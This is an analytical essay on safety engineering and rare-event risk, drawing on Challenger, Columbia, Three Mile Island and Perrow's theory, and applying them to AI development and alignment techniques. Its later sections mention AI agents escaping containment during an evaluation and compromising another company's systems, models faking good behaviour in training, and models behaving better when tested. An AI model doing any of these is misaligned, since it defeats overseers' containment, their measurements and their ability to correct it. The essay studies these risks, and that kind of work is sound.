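Leveson also holds that safety belongs to a whole system, so engineers can't establish it by checking the parts one at a time. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method based on this view, analysts model a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. In the review's example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions, and the staff who could overrule it act too late.

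The filter may have applied its rules exactly as written, and the staff may have responded within their normal time. A calculation based on how often each part fails would then leave out the danger. A second filter with the same rules would not help, but holding the answer until a person had checked it might.

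## Why abnormal events are left out: the cases compared

Analysts can lose an abnormal event at any step of a safety analysis. With reactors, rockets, driverless cars and language models, they have done so in five main ways:

| How the event dropped out | Examples | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Placed outside the scope | Ariane 5's trajectory; floods in the 2005 US study of reactor blackouts; dead traffic lights in accelerated crash tests; autonomous AI in Cohere's safety framework | No |
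| Too rare to appear in the data | A rare kind of query in a small test; failures that an altered model seldom produces; a chatbot failure once in ten million conversations | Yes, but often more than anyone can collect |
| Counted as independent | A reactor's backup generators; probably Waymo's requests to its remote operators | Only if the data include the shared cause |
| Judged not credible | Loss of both grid and backup power, before the 1988 US rule | Rarely, because quiet years seem to confirm the judgement |
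| Tolerated because earlier departures did no harm | Damaged seals on the space shuttle Challenger | No, each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable |

The rows overlap. For example, the US nuclear industry argued that the grid and the backup supply were extremely unlikely to fail together, which made sense only if the two failures were largely independent.

An engineer can correct a scope, a sample size or an assumption of independence by revising the analysis. Dismissing an event as incredible or getting used to a fault is harder to correct, because it depends on how people in an organisation interpret evidence they already have.

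### Normalization of deviance

An organisation may gradually come to accept departures from its own standards because earlier ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance". Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets each had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold in hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals, but gas began to erode them on early flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. That decision set a precedent, and they then treated later erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as expected. The report compares the engineers'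 body of experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to include each worse case that did not end in disaster. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that "we'd been rationalizing this erosion since the second flight".

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed because flights with damage were followed by flights with less or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine through repetition.

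The most important warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights. Hot gas eroded the first ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed data on cold and erosion, but did not hurry to get it, partly because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. They also counted on the second ring as a backup, although the same cold affected both. Challenger therefore belongs in three rows of the table.

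A year later, the weather was cold again. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They did not have enough data to persuade NASA, their own managers overruled them, and Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C).

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* attacked the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". Officials made this claim because erosion on one flight had reached a third of a ring's radius, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean it to crack at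 all.

The shuttle's record was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of that happening, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

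Vaughan found that NASA followed a clear decision procedure, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Following the procedure made people more confident that they had done everything possible. Senior administrators knew about the erosion but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because nobody was hiding anything.

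In 2003, foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Board found the same pattern of acceptance as with the O-rings. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But NASA documents show that after a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given earlier cases.

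### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now at work in frontier AI companies. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, so people who want to wait have to prove that a model is dangerous. Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one seem safer. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release, or may not influence them. And the companies largely define, run and enforce the evaluations meant to constrain them.

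Barkett and colleagues compare this last mechanism to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Kroll, Smart and colleagues add in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that Boeing cited a flight-control system's good record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways. Ariane 5's engineers had trusted software from Ariane 4 for much the same reason.

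The evidence that AI companies are drifting in this way is still thin. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often such drift ends that way. Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. That was a serious failure, but it does not show that OpenAI had come to regard such behaviour as acceptable.

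OpenAI paused its long-running model after the model got round restrictions. This is consistent with the theory, because NASA also grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, when a fault clearly threatened the vehicle. NASA learned to live with the ambiguous faults. At an AI company, the comparable decision would be to release a model that oversteps its instructions more often than the last one, because the absolute rate is still low. Such a decision may be reasonable once, but it would become normalization if the company then used each new rate as the baseline for the next model.

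Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on successive versions of companies' safety policies. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, whereas rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if companies are normalizing deviance. The test would be useful, but a rival's release can also bring new safety information, in which case timing alone can't show whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance.

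### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that the structure of a system can explain some accidents, even if nobody has lowered any standards. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow identifies two dangerous properties. In a system with complex interaction, failures can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can disturb the second. A tightly coupled system has little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading.

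A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that small failures in such a system will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. He calls these accidents normal because the way the system is built makes them inevitable, even if they are very rare.

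The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do, and more than half the core melted.

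A calculation shows why analysts miss such combinations. If a plant has 1,000 parts and each is independently out of order 0.1% of the time, the chance that four particular parts are out of order together is one in a trillion, which an analyst could reasonably call not credible. But there are about 41 billion sets of four, and at least four parts will be out of order about 2% of the time. Most sets are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the few that aren't.

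Perrow applies the theory narrowly and does not count Challenger as a normal accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. The San Francisco blackout doesn't fit well either, because the surge in requests was predictable, even though Waymo's fleet was tightly coupled through its remote operators.

Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on aircraft carriers. Earlier studies had suggested that most organisations doing this kind of work would eventually fail spectacularly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits that researchers have since associated with high reliability, including putting safety first, having backups, training constantly (often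 in simulations), and limiting learning by trial and error.

In Perrow's theory, a tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for debate, but a complex system needs local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange failure. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both kinds of control. Researchers on high reliability reply that an organisation can centralise its goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people doing the work.

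Perrow counters with Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, which found that high reliability theory explained them less well than Perrow's own theory did. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good. Even if Perrow is right that an accident is inevitable, it may not happen within the system's planned lifetime. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories on this point. On this account, a well-run organisation may stay reliable for years while its daily practice slowly drifts from its written procedures, and its staff may then be unable to coordinate closely when an emergency requires it.

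Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both hard to test. A long run without accidents can mean that an inevitable accident has not happened yet, and an accident at a reliable organisation can mean that it had stopped being reliable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used ideas from both theories but found neither entirely appropriate for the shuttle. The research on high reliability is also hard for AI developers to apply, because they release new models every few months and learn a good deal from what goes wrong afterwards. Reliable organisations try to limit this kind of trial and error.

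### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Analysts also dismiss events as not credible because a calculation gives them a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

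Suppose that a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so refining the model until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

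An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ariane's engineers, for example, were right about the horizontal velocity value on Ariane 4, but they had modelled the wrong rocket. Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Many of these were rounding or copying errors that might not change a conclusion, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a whole safety argument fails.

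Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. They also answer the objection that the problem can't be solved because no argument is ever certain, saying that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. This again depends on the flaws being independent. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the total risk is about one in ten million, fifty times higher.

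The least certain number is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total with a single argument is also about two in a billion. The formula therefore can't reliably replace the model's estimate, but it shows that nobody should believe an estimate of one in a billion without being extremely sure of the argument or having some other reason to think the event unlikely.

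In ARC's example, three conditions have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ if they are independent. A one-in-a-million chance that they always occur together would raise the total to about 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

AI developers use alignment techniques to make their models behave as intended. No single technique is reliable enough, so developers combine several in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability remains 10%. Even if only one failure in 100 has a cause that defeats all ten techniques, they fail together about one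 time in 1,000.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training. These are learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

- a very large or sudden jump in the model's capabilities
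- a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- narrow extra training that makes a model misbehave broadly
- tasks on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing one
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little incentive to use them.

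Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Debate might expose a model whose faked good behaviour representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering might prevent the broad misbehaviour that debate doesn't address. But in their detailed analysis, they say both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, although in their later discussion they treat this as a weakness of debate alone.

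Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on reasoning about each technique, not on records of failures. Two techniques can share a weakness without failing at the same time, so the comparison does not show how likely they are to fail together. The NRC could estimate joint failures of diesel generators from plant records, but nobody has similar figures for alignment techniques. The closest measured evidence comes from EleutherAI's anomaly detectors, which mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

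### Probabilities for software

Nancy Leveson objects that failure probabilities leave out accidents in which every component meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues, who apply her work to AI, add that trusting a low failure probability for each component gives "a false sense of control". This applies strongly to software, whose failures are systematic.

Feynman's investigation of the shuttle, however, is a good argument for estimating the probability of rare failures. NASA officials had said that for crewed flights they relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Judgments of the chance of a main engine failure ranged from 1 in 100,000 (managers) to 1 in 300 (NASA's engineers) to 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent consultant). A crude count of earlier solid-fuel rockets was more informative, with 121 failures among nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought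 that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Without any figures, it would have been harder to show that the managers' confidence was unfounded.

Software can have a stable failure rate, even though each error is systematic. If a program fails on one kind of input, and one in a million inputs is of that kind, the program fails once in a million uses. The rate depends on both the program and its inputs, so it can change completely when the inputs change, as it did when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's software. Quantifying failures works well for Waymo's injury crashes on familiar streets, and fairly well for a chatbot's common faults, because conditions change slowly and there are many cases to count. It works badly for an agent that people have just begun to trust with week-long tasks.

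Unlike a diesel generator, a language model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Leveson's approach has an advantage here because it directs attention to controls outside the model. A permission system that blocks access to donor records works whether or not the model detects a test. But someone still has to estimate how often the permission system will fail, especially against a model that repeatedly tries to get round it.

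The two approaches also differ in how much of an event people must describe beforehand. To measure a rare failure by importance sampling or splitting, a researcher first has to define it precisely enough for a program or judge to recognise. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because people usually knew about the hazards behind past disasters and failed to act. They count Three Mile Island among these disasters, but Perrow says its designers had not conceived of some of the interactions that occurred there. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to describe the event, since most of the separate failures were familiar but their combination was new.

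Leveson's method requires less detail, because analysts can keep a dangerous command on their list without knowing how often it will occur. In a quantitative analysis, they might leave out the same hazard because they can't estimate its frequency. But analysts using Leveson's method still have to decide which harms to prevent and which controls to include, so they can miss a harm that nobody has imagined. They may also list hundreds of dangerous commands, and they need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is to decide which to deal with first.
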